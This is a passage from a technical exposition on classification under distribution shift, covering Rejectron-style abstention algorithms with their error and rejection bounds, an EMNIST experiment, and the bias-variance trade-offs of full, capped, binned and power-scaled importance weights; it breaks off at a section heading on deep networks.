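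If all the training examples are negative, the positive interval could lie in the gap between any two neighbouring training inputs. A learner that knows nothing about Q must either reject every gap, and so nearly all future inputs from P, or accept some gap where many inputs from Q might be positive. With unlabelled test inputs, the learner can instead reject only the gaps that contain more than k of them and predict "negative" elsewhere. Because the true interval fits inside a single gap, the learner makes at most k errors on the test set.

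### Rejectron

Rejectron, an algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues, applies the same idea to any class of classifiers. It takes a threshold ε and works as follows.

1. Fit h to the labelled training data by ERM. Start by accepting every input.
2. Search the class for a rival classifier c that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on as many accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If the rival disagrees with h on at most a fraction ε of the test set, stop. Otherwise, reject every input on which h and c disagree, and return to step 2.

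To find the rival, the algorithm maximises a score:

(share of test inputs that are accepted and on which c and h disagree) − Λ · (share of training inputs on which c and h disagree).

The weight Λ is normally n + 1. A single disagreement on the training data then lowers the score by (n + 1)/n, which is more than the largest possible gain of 1 from the test data. Since h would score zero, the highest-scoring rival must agree with h on every training input.

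#### A run with twenty inputs

Suppose the training inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 20, all labelled negative. The class consists of intervals, including the empty one, and ERM returns the empty interval, so h labels everything negative. Of the 20 test inputs, seven lie between 6 and 7, five between 13 and 14, and two between 2 and 3. The other six each lie alone in a gap, including one between 7 and 8. The threshold is 0.15.

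| Round | Where the best rival lies | Accepted test inputs it labels positive | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | between 6 and 7 | 7 | 0.35 | reject its interval |
| 2 | between 13 and 14 | 5 | 0.25 | reject its interval |
| 3 | between 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.10 | stop |

In the first round, a longer interval that also included the test input between 7 and 8 would contain the training input at 7, so its score would be 8/20 − 21/20 = −0.65.

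Ordinary ERM can carry out the search. The algorithm builds an artificial dataset from 21 copies of each training input with h's label, "negative", and one copy of each accepted test input with the opposite label, "positive". An interval between 6 and 7 that covers the seven test inputs makes 13 errors on this dataset, while any interval that contains a training input makes at least 21, so the interval with the fewest errors is the best rival.

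Rejectron has now rejected 12 of the 20 test inputs and none of the training inputs. If the true interval lies between 6 and 7, the algorithm has avoided seven mistakes and rejected five negative inputs unnecessarily. If the true interval lies between 2 and 3, the algorithm makes two mistakes, or 10% of the test set. The algorithm cannot distinguish these cases, but its error is at most 15% in every case.

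### Why errors and rejections stay low

The bound on errors holds because the true rule f is one of the possible rivals. Since f belongs to the class, ERM finds a classifier h with no training errors, so f and h agree on every training input. On the accepted test inputs, they disagree exactly where h is wrong. If these errors made up more than a fraction ε of the test set, f would score above ε and the algorithm could not stop. The argument does not require the learner to identify f.

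The loop ends because each completed round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test set, so there can only be fewer than 1/ε completed rounds. With ε = 0.15, the maximum is six.

The bound on errors holds for any test set, including one chosen by an adversary who has seen both h and the algorithm's code. It therefore covers a spammer who relies on sending the same misclassified image many times. Each copy raises the score of every rival classifier that labels the image correctly, and enough copies cause Rejectron to reject the image. The spammer can still get misclassified images past the classifier, but only up to a fraction ε of the test set.

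We must still show that the algorithm rejects few new inputs from P. It rejects none of the n training inputs, because every rival agrees with h on them. Goldwasser and colleagues compare these inputs with n fresh ones from P. We can imagine drawing all 2n inputs first and then choosing n of them at random for training. If the final classifier rejects k of the 2n, the probability that all k are fresh is at most 2⁻ᵏ. Many rejections are therefore unlikely for any one set S fixed in advance.

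The algorithm does choose S after seeing the data, so the proof has to allow for every set it might choose. Here the complexity of the class matters. The VC dimension d is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Intervals have d = 2, because they can give two points any combination of labels, but cannot label three points positive, negative, positive. A class of VC dimension d can label 2n inputs in at most about (2n)^d ways. After T rounds, S depends on h and T rivals, so there are at most about (2n)^(d(T+1)) possibilities. Since T is below 1/ε, the share of fresh inputs that the algorithm rejects is, with high probability, at most of order

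d · log(n) / (n · ε).

A lower threshold therefore means fewer errors but more rejections. The two bounds balance when ε is of order √(d/n), apart from a logarithmic factor.

### How much data the guarantee needs

In the version for fresh inputs from both distributions, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

err_Q ≤ 2ε* and rej_P ≤ ε*, where ε* = √(8d · ln(2n)/n) + 8 · ln(16/δ)/n.

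For intervals with δ = 0.05 and 1,000 inputs of each kind, ε* is about 0.39 and the bound on test error is 79%, which is too high to be useful. With 100,000 of each, the bounds are about 9% for test error and 4.5% for rejections.

Without a shift, ERM's error under the same assumptions is of order d/n, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving that error takes about twice as much data, compared with about four times as much to halve the PQ learning bound.

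No algorithm can improve on √(d/n) for every class. The proof uses a class whose classifiers label exactly d whole numbers positive. For d = 2 and n = 10,000, let P be uniform over the numbers from 1 to 80,000 and Q uniform over those from 1 to 400, with both positive numbers hidden at random among the first 400. The training data should include about 47 of these 400 numbers, which leaves about 353 whose labels the learner does not know. It has three options for them:

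- If it rejects them, it rejects 353/80,000, or about 0.44%, of P.
- If it labels them negative, it misses on average about 1.8 positive numbers, each with probability 1/400 under Q, which is also an error of about 0.44%.
- If it labels them positive, it is wrong on nearly 88% of Q.

By comparison, d/n is 0.02%. More unlabelled test inputs do not help, because P and Q do not depend on where the positive numbers are. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that if an adversary chooses the test set, the learner needs at least on the order of d/ε² training inputs and as many test inputs.

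The square root appears even when the learner knows both distributions. Such a learner could reject every x with P(x) < ε · Q(x). The rejected region has probability below ε under P. Everywhere else, Q(x) is at most P(x)/ε, so h's test error there is at most its error under the training distribution divided by ε. If the training-distribution error is of order d/n, choosing ε = √(d/n) makes the bounds on both the rejection probability under P and the test error of order √(d/n). In the running example, a threshold of 0.03 would reject groups C and D, and a threshold of 0.02 would reject only D.

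A learner usually cannot find this region from samples. Goldwasser and colleagues note that, with N possible inputs, it takes on the order of √N samples to tell whether P and Q are equal or have disjoint supports. Rejectron avoids this problem because it only needs to compare the samples in regions where two classifiers from the class disagree, rather than estimate P(x)/Q(x) at individual inputs.

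Ben-David and Urner's hard problem is consistent with the PQ learning guarantee, because basic PQ learning assumes the class contains a perfect classifier, and the class in their problem has no good classifier for the training distribution. When the class contains a perfect classifier and the density ratio is small, ERM already does well without abstaining, so PQ learning helps mainly where the ratio is very large or infinite. The PQ guarantee weakens when labels are noisy or no classifier in the class is perfect.

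### The unsupervised variant

URejectron, the unsupervised version, chooses what to reject without labels. In each round, it looks for a pair of classifiers that agree on every training input but disagree on many accepted test inputs, and it rejects the inputs on which they disagree. The error argument is much the same as before, because h and f are one such pair. Goldwasser and colleagues prove nearly identical bounds. The user can combine the resulting set S with any separately trained ERM classifier from the class. The method also works with more than two labels.

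URejectron ignores the training labels, which can lead to unnecessary rejections. Suppose that the training inputs are again the whole numbers from 1 to 20, but 9, 10 and 11 are positive. Every interval that fits these labels is negative between 6 and 7, so Rejectron never rejects there. URejectron also considers pairs of intervals that do not fit the labels, such as the empty interval and an interval between 6 and 7. It therefore rejects a dense cluster of test inputs in that gap, even though the training labels imply that they are negative. URejectron also needs a more powerful form of ERM that can search over pairs of classifiers.

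In both versions, the learner must have a batch of test inputs before it decides what to reject. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that the method can be useful even when a platform needs answers at once. The platform could classify each image immediately and run the selection algorithm daily, flagging rejected images for inspection. They also mention cases where a platform has test inputs but cannot label them, such as private messages that it may not let its staff read.

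### An experiment with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simple version of URejectron on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lowercase letters (a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t) and built two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half the images in each test set were new examples of the same lowercase letters. In the first set, the other half were uppercase versions, which the classifier had to recognise as the same letters. For the other half of the second set, they imitated a spammer by taking one image of each letter that the trained classifier got wrong and making 3,000 copies of it, each with a single pixel changed by an amount too small to see.

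They compared their method with SelectiveNet, a neural network by Geifman and El-Yaniv that learns to classify and to abstain at the same time. SelectiveNet trains only on labelled examples from P and needs a target coverage, which they set to 70%.

| Images | SelectiveNet's rejection rate | SelectiveNet's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase, from P | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Half uppercase | 45.89% | 0.81% |
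| Half repeated errors | 24.04% | 76.78% |

On the first test set, nearly all the images SelectiveNet rejected were uppercase letters, and it made few mistakes on the rest. A classifier can therefore detect some unfamiliar inputs without access to a test batch, though this result doesn't show how well such confidence scores work under natural shifts. SelectiveNet failed on the repeated errors because it evaluates each image separately. Any method that fixes its rejection rule before receiving test inputs has this weakness, since an attacker who finds one accepted mistake can repeat it.

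The 76.78% error rate among accepted images is hard to reconcile with the rest of the description. If SelectiveNet rejected 24.04% of the test set and accepted every altered copy, the copies would make up at most 66% of the images it labelled. It made almost no mistakes on ordinary lowercase letters, so its error rate should not have exceeded that. The calculation may have used a different denominator, but the error rate was very high either way.

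#### A classifier that separates training from test inputs

The version of URejectron in the experiment ran for only one round and did not search for pairs of classifiers. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a random forest or a neural network to tell training images from test images. They rejected images that this model scored as unlikely to come from P and labelled the rest with an ordinary classifier. They report that a suitable cut-off gave a low rejection rate on P and a low error rate on the accepted images in each test set. They show these results only as curves.

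The same kind of model can estimate importance weights, so choosing a cut-off amounts to choosing a maximum density ratio. In the running example, with samples of equal size, a cut-off of 0.1 would reject C as well as D, even though C has some training labels.

The experiment shows that the approach can work, but the two test sets were favourable to it. Half of each set came from P, so the ideal output is about 2/3 for a lowercase letter and should be close to 0 for uppercase letters and repeated errors. Most cut-offs between these values would do well. A gradual shift, as between B and C, leaves no such gap. A user can check the rejection rate on P with held-out training inputs, but needs test labels to check the error on Q. Goldwasser and colleagues had those labels when they drew their curves.

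The guarantee for URejectron also does not cover this simplified method. Kalai and Kanade give a four-point example in which it fails. Each classifier in the class has a straight boundary through the origin. The training inputs are two opposite points, u and −u, and the test inputs are these two and another opposite pair, v and −v. The labels of u and −u do not determine those of v and −v, so a learner should keep the first pair and reject the second. But any line through the origin puts the two points of each pair on opposite sides, so no classifier in the class can separate one pair from the other. A more flexible model could separate them, but flexible models can also detect differences unrelated to the labels, such as a new scanner's slightly darker images.

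### Distinguishers with guarantees

Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, avoids this failure by dividing the inputs according to the label h gives them. Within each part, it trains a series of models to select test inputs but almost no training inputs, and it rejects any input that at least one of them selects. In the four-point example, h puts u and −u in different parts, as it does v and −v. Each part then contains one point from each pair, and a line through the origin can separate these two points.

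The division helps for the same reason that Rejectron's error bound holds. If h makes many mistakes on test inputs in the part where it predicts "negative", the misclassified inputs are positive under the true rule f, while nearly all the training inputs in that part are negative. So f separates the mistakes from the training data, and it is a model the algorithm could find.

Other learners, called "testable distribution shift" (TDS) learners, may reject the whole test set when they detect a harmful shift. They must accept it when P and Q are equal, and if they accept, their classifier must have low test error. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that any efficient TDS learner that works for every P can be converted into an efficient PQ learner.

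The conversion begins by running the TDS learner. If it accepts, the PQ learner uses its classifier and rejects nothing. If it rejects, its decision shows that the test sample differs from a training sample. Klivans and colleagues replace the inputs of one sample with those of the other, one at a time, until the decision becomes noticeably more or less likely. This gives them a test that can tell a single training input from a single test input slightly better than chance. They use such tests to split the inputs into regions until each region is of one of these types:

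- The TDS learner accepts the region, so the PQ learner uses its classifier there.
- The region's probability under P is at most ε times its probability under Q, so the PQ learner rejects it.
- The region's probability under Q is at most ε times its probability under P, so any label will do.

Adding up the regions gives a rejection rate of at most ε on P and an error of at most 2ε on Q.

A PQ learner cannot always reject test inputs until the remaining ones resemble the training data. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, test inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the learnt classifier labels everything from 0 upwards positive. The classifier therefore labels half of the training inputs positive and all of the test inputs positive. The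 learner must accept nearly all inputs between 0 and 1, or it would reject too much of the training distribution P, so the accepted test inputs can never match P.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore require only that accepted test inputs are not much more common than training inputs in certain regions. They check this separately for inputs the classifier labels positive and inputs it labels negative, much as Slice-and-Dice does. Each check compares the averages of simple polynomials over the training and test samples. If an average is far higher on the test sample, some region must contain disproportionately many test inputs. The algorithm rejects that region and checks again. Each rejected region contains a much larger share of the test sample than of the training sample, so the total rejected from P stays small. Unlike Rejectron, the method requires P to have a known form, such as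 a normal distribution, but in return it runs in manageable time for several classes on which Rejectron's ERM step may be intractable.

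## When reweighting lowers test error and when it raises it

Abstention can deal with group D, but groups A, B and C, which do have labels, still need a fitted predictor. Choosing between ERM and importance weighting for these groups means trading off bias against variance. The bias is the gap between the predictor that a method approaches with unlimited data and the best predictor in the model class for the test distribution. ERM has this bias only if the model is misspecified. The variance is how much the fitted predictor changes between training samples. Weighting usually increases it because a few heavily weighted examples then determine much of the fit.

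### Effective sample size

Suppose we average n measurements, each with noise of variance σ², and give measurement i the weight w_i. The weighted average has variance σ² · Σw_i² / (Σw_i)². An unweighted average of (Σw_i)² / Σw_i² measurements would have the same variance, so this number is called the effective sample size. It equals n when all the weights are equal.

For 1,000 training examples in the running example, the expected counts give:

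| Group | Examples | Weight | Sum of weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.11 | 100 | 11 |
| B | 90 | 4.4 | 400 | 1,778 |
| C | 10 | 40 | 400 | 16,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 900 | 17,789 |

The effective sample size is 900²/17,789, or about 46. The ten examples from group C account for 90% of the sum of squared weights, so they cause most of the reduction in effective sample size. Weighting also raises the standard error of the constant model's estimate, from about 0.011 for the ERM estimate of 0.866 to about 0.071 for the weighted estimate of 0.46.

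An effective sample size computed from the sample can be misleading. With 100 training examples, one of them from C, it is about 4.6. If none are from C, the effective sample size rises to 14, although the sample now has no information about 40% of test inputs.

### Where the two methods break even

In the running example, the ERM constant is so far from the best constant that the extra variance hardly matters. Suppose instead that the true probabilities of a positive label are 0.60 in A, 0.55 in B and 0.50 in C. A constant model is still misspecified, but only mildly. ERM now approaches 0.595, while the best constant for test inputs from these groups is 0.533. Measured as the mean squared distance from that best constant, the errors with n training examples are approximately

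- ERM: 0.061² + 0.24/n
- importance weighting: 5.5/n

With 1,000 examples, the error is 0.0040 for ERM and 0.0055 for weighting, so weighting makes the predictor worse. With 10,000, the errors are 0.0038 and 0.0006. The two errors are equal at about 1,400 examples. In the original example, the same formula gives equal errors at about 30 examples, which is too few for the approximation to be reliable.

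Fitting the model with and without weights gives a user some idea of which case applies. As Wen and colleagues explain, Halbert White used this comparison in 1981 to detect misspecification, since weighted and unweighted fits of a correct model approach the same limit. With 1,000 examples from the original problem, the expected gap between the two constants is 0.41, about six times its standard error. With 1,000 examples from the milder problem, it is 0.061, less than one standard error. The gap there reaches one standard error at about 1,400 examples, where the two methods perform equally well. A gap too small to detect is therefore weak evidence that the model is correct, but it suggests that full weighting would not help much at that sample size.

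### When the weights have no finite second moment

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, studied how badly importance weighting can perform even when the density ratio is known exactly. In their two-dimensional example, half of the training inputs cluster around (0, 0) and half around (2, 0), while the test inputs cluster around (0, 0) and (0, 2). Points within distance 1 of the origin are positive and all others are negative. The classifier must be a straight line that touches the circle of radius 1 around the origin, so the model is misspecified. ERM would tend to pick a line that separates the two training clusters, which would mislabel most of the test cluster around (0, 2).

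Weighting should correct this, but its success depends on how widely the training inputs are spread. When their standard deviation was 0.75 times that of the test inputs, the weighted classifier converged fairly quickly. When it was 0.3 times, the test error with 5,000 training examples still averaged close to 50% over 40 runs and varied widely between them.

#### Two normal distributions

Cortes and colleagues explain the difference by the second moment of the weights, which is the average of w(x)² over training inputs. Let training inputs be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and test inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation t. The second moment is the integral of Q(x)²/P(x), and this integrand is proportional to

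exp[ −x² · (1/t² − 1/(2s²)) ].

If t² is less than 2s², the integrand shrinks in the tails and the integral equals s² / (t · √(2s² − t²)). Otherwise, the integrand doesn't shrink and the second moment is infinite. So the weights have a finite second moment only if the standard deviation of the training inputs is more than about 0.71 times that of the test inputs. The ratio of 0.75 in the plane just meets this condition, and 0.3 fails it.

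| Test standard deviation (training = 1) | Second moment of the weights | Approximate effective size of 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1.2 | 1.11 | 900 |
| 1.3 | 1.38 | 720 |
| 1.4 | 3.57 | 280 |
| 1.42 | infinite | no stable value |

The second moments of the weights multiply across independent input dimensions. A test standard deviation of 1.3 in each of 20 dimensions gives a second moment of about 640, which leaves fewer than two effective examples out of 1,000.

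Cortes and colleagues also consider two distributions with the same centre, where the training standard deviation is 1 and the test standard deviation is 10. The largest of n training inputs is typically near √(2 ln n), and its weight is of order n^0.99. With 1,000 examples, this input is at about 3.7 and has a weight of about 93, while inputs near zero have a weight of 0.1. The weighted fit therefore depends mostly on a handful of extreme examples. About 71% of test inputs also lie further from zero than 3.7, so most of the test distribution is outside the range of the training data.

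Unbounded weights can be harmless. Shalizi (2012), in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, gives the example of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means of 0 and 0.05. Their density ratio has no upper limit, but it is only about 4.5 even thirty standard deviations from the centre, and the second moment of the weights is 1.0025. For two normal distributions with equal standard deviations, the second moment is exp(a²), where a is the distance between the means in standard deviations. It is 2.7 when a is 1, 55 when a is 2 and about 8,100 when a is 3.

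#### The bounds and the Rényi divergence

The second moment also has an interpretation as a distance between distributions. The Rényi divergence of order 2 between Q and P is

D₂ = log₂ Σ Q(x) · Q(x)/P(x),

and 2 to the power D₂, written d₂, equals the average of w(x)² over training inputs. The variance of the weights is d₂ − 1, and the effective sample size is roughly n/d₂. Group D makes the divergence infinite in the running example. For A, B and C alone, with their test shares rescaled to sum to 1, d₂ is about 22 and D₂ about 4.5 bits.

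Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and no weight exceeds M. For a predictor h fixed in advance, Cortes and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the test risk is at most

(weighted training loss) + 2M · ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2d₂ · ln(1/δ)/n).

For groups A to C, M is about 44 after rescaling. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the two added terms come to 0.45, compared with 0.08 if P and Q were the same. A simpler bound that uses only M would add about 1.9, which makes it uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. The bound that uses the second moment is tighter because weights of 44 are rare in the training data.

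When the weights have no upper limit but d₂ is finite, Cortes and colleagues prove a weaker bound that covers every predictor in the class at once. The added term is

2^(5/4) · √d₂ · [ (p · ln(2en/p) + ln(4/δ)) / n ]^(3/8),

where p is the pseudo-dimension of the losses (a version of the VC dimension for functions with numerical values). The exponent of 3/8, instead of the usual 1/2, means that halving this term takes more than six times as much data, not four. The bound is also loose. With p = 2, 1,000 examples and Shalizi's two nearly identical distributions, the added term is 0.55.

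Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound for bounded weights. If the class includes a predictor that is always wrong and n is large enough, then for some predictor in the class, the weighted training loss differs from the test risk by at least √((d₂ − 1)/(4n)) with a fixed positive probability. This confirms only that d₂ affects the accuracy of the estimated risks. A learner may still choose well if the estimates are least accurate for predictors it would never choose. The weighted loss is also less noisy for a predictor that makes few mistakes at heavily weighted inputs.

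Dividing the weights by their sum doesn't solve the problem. It keeps every weight from exceeding 1, but it biases the estimate of the test risk, and one example can still outweigh all the others together. Cortes and colleagues show that when the second moment is finite, normalised and ordinary weights give nearly the same result in large samples.

### Which models need correction

The second moment describes the drawback of weighting. The benefit depends on the model, and Wen and colleagues define two conditions under which it is zero. The first is that the model class contains a *pointwise dominator*, a predictor with the lowest expected loss at every input. The second is that it contains a *dominant strategy*, which only needs the lowest average loss under every reweighting in some set, such as all plausible changes in the mix of patients. A correct model with log loss contains a pointwise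 dominator, and a pointwise dominator is a dominant strategy for any bounded set of reweightings.

The second condition is more useful in practice. Almost every model of real data is somewhat wrong, so requiring a correct model would nearly always lead to the conclusion that correction is needed. Wen and colleagues illustrate the difference with straight lines fitted to three kinds of curve:

- If the truth is a cubic curve and test inputs fall in a short section of it, the best line for that section may differ greatly from the best line overall, and weighting can help a lot.
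- If the truth is a slightly wavy line that one straight line follows closely everywhere, that line has a loss close to the minimum under any test distribution, and weighting has little to correct.
- If the truth is a straight line except at a single point, weighting matters only if test inputs concentrate at that point. The point might be a cancer patient whose tumour disappeared without treatment, and it is unlikely that a test population would consist of such patients.

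Their experiments support this account. Weighting methods reduced the test loss on data on liver disease and car fuel consumption, for which the check described earlier, comparing ERM with a predictor trained against an adversary, had shown linear models to be inadequate. On the datasets where a linear model did relatively well, weighting brought no significant improvement and sometimes increased the loss, which Wen and colleagues attribute to noise. One of these datasets was used to predict the survival time of cancer patients. Patients with stages 1 to 3 made up about a tenth of its training data and nearly two thirds of its test data, so even a large shift need not make weighting worthwhile. However, the liver data had an artificial shift that favoured test points with high losses, so the size of the gain there is weak evidence about natural shifts.

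#### Convergence to different targets

Gogolashvili and colleagues extended the analysis of misspecification to kernel ridge regression, which covers both simple and very flexible models. They allow any weights v(x) for which P(x) · v(x) is itself a distribution, P′(x). Equal weights correspond to P′ = P, and exact importance weights to P′ = Q. As the sample grows, the fitted function approaches the function in the class that is closest to the truth under P′. They prove that, with high probability, its distance from the best function for Q is at most

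√G · (a term that shrinks as n grows) + (the distance between the best functions for P′ and Q).

G measures how far P′ is from Q. It can be taken as the largest value of Q(x)/P′(x), so it is 1 for exact weights and at most the maximum density ratio for ERM. The shrinking term depends on the moments of v(x), so very uneven weights make it larger. The last term does not shrink, but it is zero for exact weights, and for any weights when the class contains the truth. In that case, the user should pick weights that make the first term small, which may well be equal weights.

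This result assumes that the class contains a best function, which is a real restriction for flexible kernels. A Gaussian kernel can approximate any reasonable function arbitrarily closely, so if the true function lies outside its class, every approximation can be improved and none is best. The last term is therefore nonzero mainly for classes that can approximate only some functions, such as linear functions, polynomials of fixed degree, or sums of separate functions of each input.

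#### Model capacity

Two simulations by Gogolashvili and colleagues show how the benefit of reweighting depends on the model. The true function was exp(−1/x^(2k)), observed with a little noise. Training inputs had mean 0 and variance 0.5, and test inputs had mean 1.5 and variance 0.3. With these settings, the density ratio is at most about 360 and its second moment is about 27, so weighting reduces the effective sample size to about 1/27 of the actual size.

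One simulation used polynomials of degrees 1 to 7 with k = 1. Weighting clearly helped at degree 1, where the unweighted line fitted the training data but predicted test data badly. The other simulation used a Gaussian kernel. With k = 1 and the best penalty for each method, ERM had a slightly lower test error than weighting. Weighting had the lower error with k = 25, where the true function is almost a step, which smooth functions approximate poorly.

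The last result does not follow directly from their theorem, because the Gaussian kernel could approximate even this function closely with enough data and a small enough penalty. The result suggests that a flexible model can behave like a misspecified one when the sample is limited. Adding capacity therefore reduces the need for weights, but the amount needed depends on the true function and the amount of data.

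### Partial corrections

Several compromises between equal weights and full importance weights accept some bias for lower variance. The table compares them for the constant model, using groups A to C. The true probabilities in these groups are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 in the original example, and 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50 in the milder one. Test losses for the original example assume unlimited data. For the milder example, models are trained on 1,000 examples, and the errors are mean squared distances from the best constant.

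| Weights | A | B | C | Effective size of 1,000 examples | Test loss, original example (bits) | Error, milder example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (ERM) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.51 | 0.0040 |
| Square root of w | 0.33 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 340 | 1.09 | 0.0022 |
| w capped at 10 | 0.11 | 4.4 | 10 | 129 | 0.94 | 0.0022 |
| B and C share a weight | 0.11 | 8 | 8 | 126 | 0.95 | 0.0023 |
| Full importance weights | 0.11 | 4.4 | 40 | 46 | 0.89 | 0.0055 |

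In the milder example, each compromise has only slightly more than half the error of ERM and less than half that of full weighting. In the original example, full weighting is best, although capping the weights at 10 adds only 0.05 bits of error.

#### Powers of the ratio

Raising each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1 shrinks the large weights most. As the training set grows, the fit approaches the best predictor for a distribution proportional to P(x)^(1−λ) · Q(x)^λ, which lies between the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. If the model is misspecified, more data will not remove this bias unless λ rises towards 1.

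Zhang and colleagues derive the large-sample variance of a linear regression fitted in this way, for a fixed λ and a known ratio. It has two parts, one from label noise and one from the model's approximation error, and both contain w(x)^(2λ). Large weights can therefore cause variance even when the labels have no noise. For instance, the slope of a straight line fitted to points that lie exactly on a parabola depends on which points happen to carry the large weights.

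#### Truncation

Capping the weights at D limits the influence of any one example, but it under-represents the inputs whose weights exceed the cap. In the table, a cap of 10 gives group C a quarter of its proper influence.

Theory supports truncating the weights when the ratio is unbounded. For a finite-dimensional class, the general guarantee that Gogolashvili and colleagues give for weights without an upper limit can be as slow as n^(−1/4). They show that if the ratio is known and its moments don't grow too fast, a cap that rises at a suitable rate with n brings the rate arbitrarily close to n^(−1/2). Reducing the error bound tenfold may therefore take 10,000 times as much data without the cap, but only about 100 times as much with it.

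In Cortes and colleagues' two-cluster problem, with a standard deviation ratio of 0.75, truncating the weights had no effect until the cap reached the largest 1% of them, and then it made the classifier worse. They expect capping to help less when the large weights are correct than when they are estimation errors. Their result is compatible with the theorem, which lets the cap rise with the sample size, because a cap that is too low removes the examples that a misspecified model needs.

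#### Shared weights and latent spaces

Cortes and colleagues had more success when they sorted the training examples by weight, divided them into equal-sized bins and gave every example its bin's average weight. Using a single bin is equivalent to ERM, and giving each example its own bin is equivalent to full importance weighting. When they chose the number of bins by tenfold cross-validation, the classifier converged faster than with full weights. Unlike capping, binning preserves the total weight, but it ignores differences in weight within a bin.

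Their theory recommends weights u(x) that balance the average of |w(x) − u(x)| against the second moment of u(x). Neither quantity depends on the model. Gogolashvili and colleagues object that the best weights do depend on it, because a misspecified class adds a bias that a well-specified one lacks. The running example supports them. Equal weights differ from w(x) by the same amount for both models, but they are a poor choice for the constant model and, as shown earlier, better than full weights for the two-parameter logistic regression.

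Weighting in a latent space applies the same averaging to a summary z of the input, such as a few features that a neural network has learnt. The ratio Q(z)/P(z) equals the average of w(x) over training inputs with the same summary, so its second moment is never larger than that of w(x). However, this method needs the stronger assumption that labels have the same distribution given z in training and test. Suppose that z does not distinguish B from C. Both groups get a weight of 8, as in the table, but 56% of labels in the merged group are positive in training and only 40% at test time. The shift within the merged group looks like a change in the labelling rule, and no weight based on z can correct it.

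#### Averaging over degrees of correction

Zhang and colleagues' mixture of fits with different exponents λ, described earlier, avoids committing to a single value.

In the milder example, the best mixture of just the ERM constant and the fully weighted constant gives the weighted one a share of about 42%. Its error is 0.0024, compared with 0.0040 for the ERM constant alone and 0.0055 for the weighted constant alone. But the best share depends on ERM's bias, which is smaller here than the standard error of its estimate, so a learner that has to estimate the share will lose some of the gain. Zhang and colleagues claim only that their method often improves on rules that select one exponent, in the simulations and the real-data application they tried.

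### Known and estimated ratios

Much of the theory in this section treats w(x) as known and so ignores the error from estimating it, which can be larger than the sampling noise. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the hardest case, where the ratio is both unknown and unbounded. In its example, training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and test inputs have density −ln x, so the ratio is also −ln x. This ratio grows without limit near zero, although its second moment is only 2.

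Kernel methods can only produce bounded functions on the input spaces they consider, so they cannot represent this ratio directly. Liu and colleagues therefore start with the *relative density ratio*, which compares Q with a mixture of the two distributions:

φ(x) = Q(x) / [(1 − α) · P(x) + α · Q(x)],

where α is a number between 0 and 1. This ratio never exceeds 1/α. They estimate φ from unlabelled inputs, cap the estimate just below 1/α, and convert it back by the formula

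w(x) = (1 − α) · φ(x) / (1 − α · φ(x)).

With α = 1/2, the relative ratios for groups A to D are 0.2, 1.63, 1.95 and 2. Group D reaches the maximum, so its weight would be infinite without the cap. Converting relative ratios to weights magnifies errors near the maximum. For group C, an estimate of 1.90 instead of 1.95 gives a weight of 19 instead of 40, and an estimate of 1.98 gives 99.

The convergence rate shows the cost of this magnification. If φ has smoothness ι (at least 1/2, with larger values meaning smoother) and the mth moment of w(x) under P is finite, the error in the estimated ratio shrinks as

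N^(−(1 − 4/m) · ι/(2ι + 1)), apart from constants,

where N is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution. The exponent is negative only if m is greater than 4. The theorem formally allows any m above 2, but a finite second moment, which is enough for Cortes and colleagues when the ratio is known, gives no convergence guarantee here.

The estimated weights then go into a kernel regression with n labelled examples. Liu and colleagues prove a nearly optimal rate when all moments of the ratio are finite and N, the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, is at least n^(1 + 1/(2ι)). With 1,000 labelled examples, this minimum is n², or a million, for ι = 1/2 and about 32,000 for ι = 1. These figures ignore the constants in the theorem, so they show only how fast the requirement grows. Liu and colleagues argue that unlabelled data are often easy to obtain, which is true of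 web text but less so of scans from a new disease.

| Result | Density ratio | Condition on the ratio | Condition on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortes and colleagues, unbounded weights | known | finite second moment | finite pseudo-dimension, may be misspecified |
| Gogolashvili and colleagues, exact or capped weights | known | bounded, or moments that grow slowly | contains a best function for Q |
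| Zhang and colleagues, one exponent | known | finite moments involving the weights and features | linear, may be misspecified |
| Zhang and colleagues, averaging | estimated | bounded | linear, may be misspecified |
| Liu and colleagues, near-optimal rate | estimated | all moments finite | contains the truth |

Liu and colleagues assume that the kernel class contains the true function and leave the misspecified case, where weighting can correct the most, for future work. When the class does contain the true function, weights are useful mainly because unweighted training may converge more slowly if the ratio is unbounded. Zhang and colleagues allow a misspecified model with estimated weights, but they require a bounded ratio. None of the results in the table gives a guarantee for a simple model with an unknown ratio and heavy tails. Users in that situation have to cap the weights or raise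 them to a power, and they must choose the cap or power using noisy, weighted estimates of the test error.

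## Whether reweighting changes what deep networks learn

Importance weighting changes a model by changing how its errors are distributed across the training examples. The weighted constant predicts group C better than the ERM constant does because its errors in group A are larger. A deep neural network often has enough parameters to fit every training example, so this trade-off disappears and the weights may have no lasting effect. This problem arises even when the weights are exact and moderate, so it is separate from the variance of the weights.

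### An effect that fades during training

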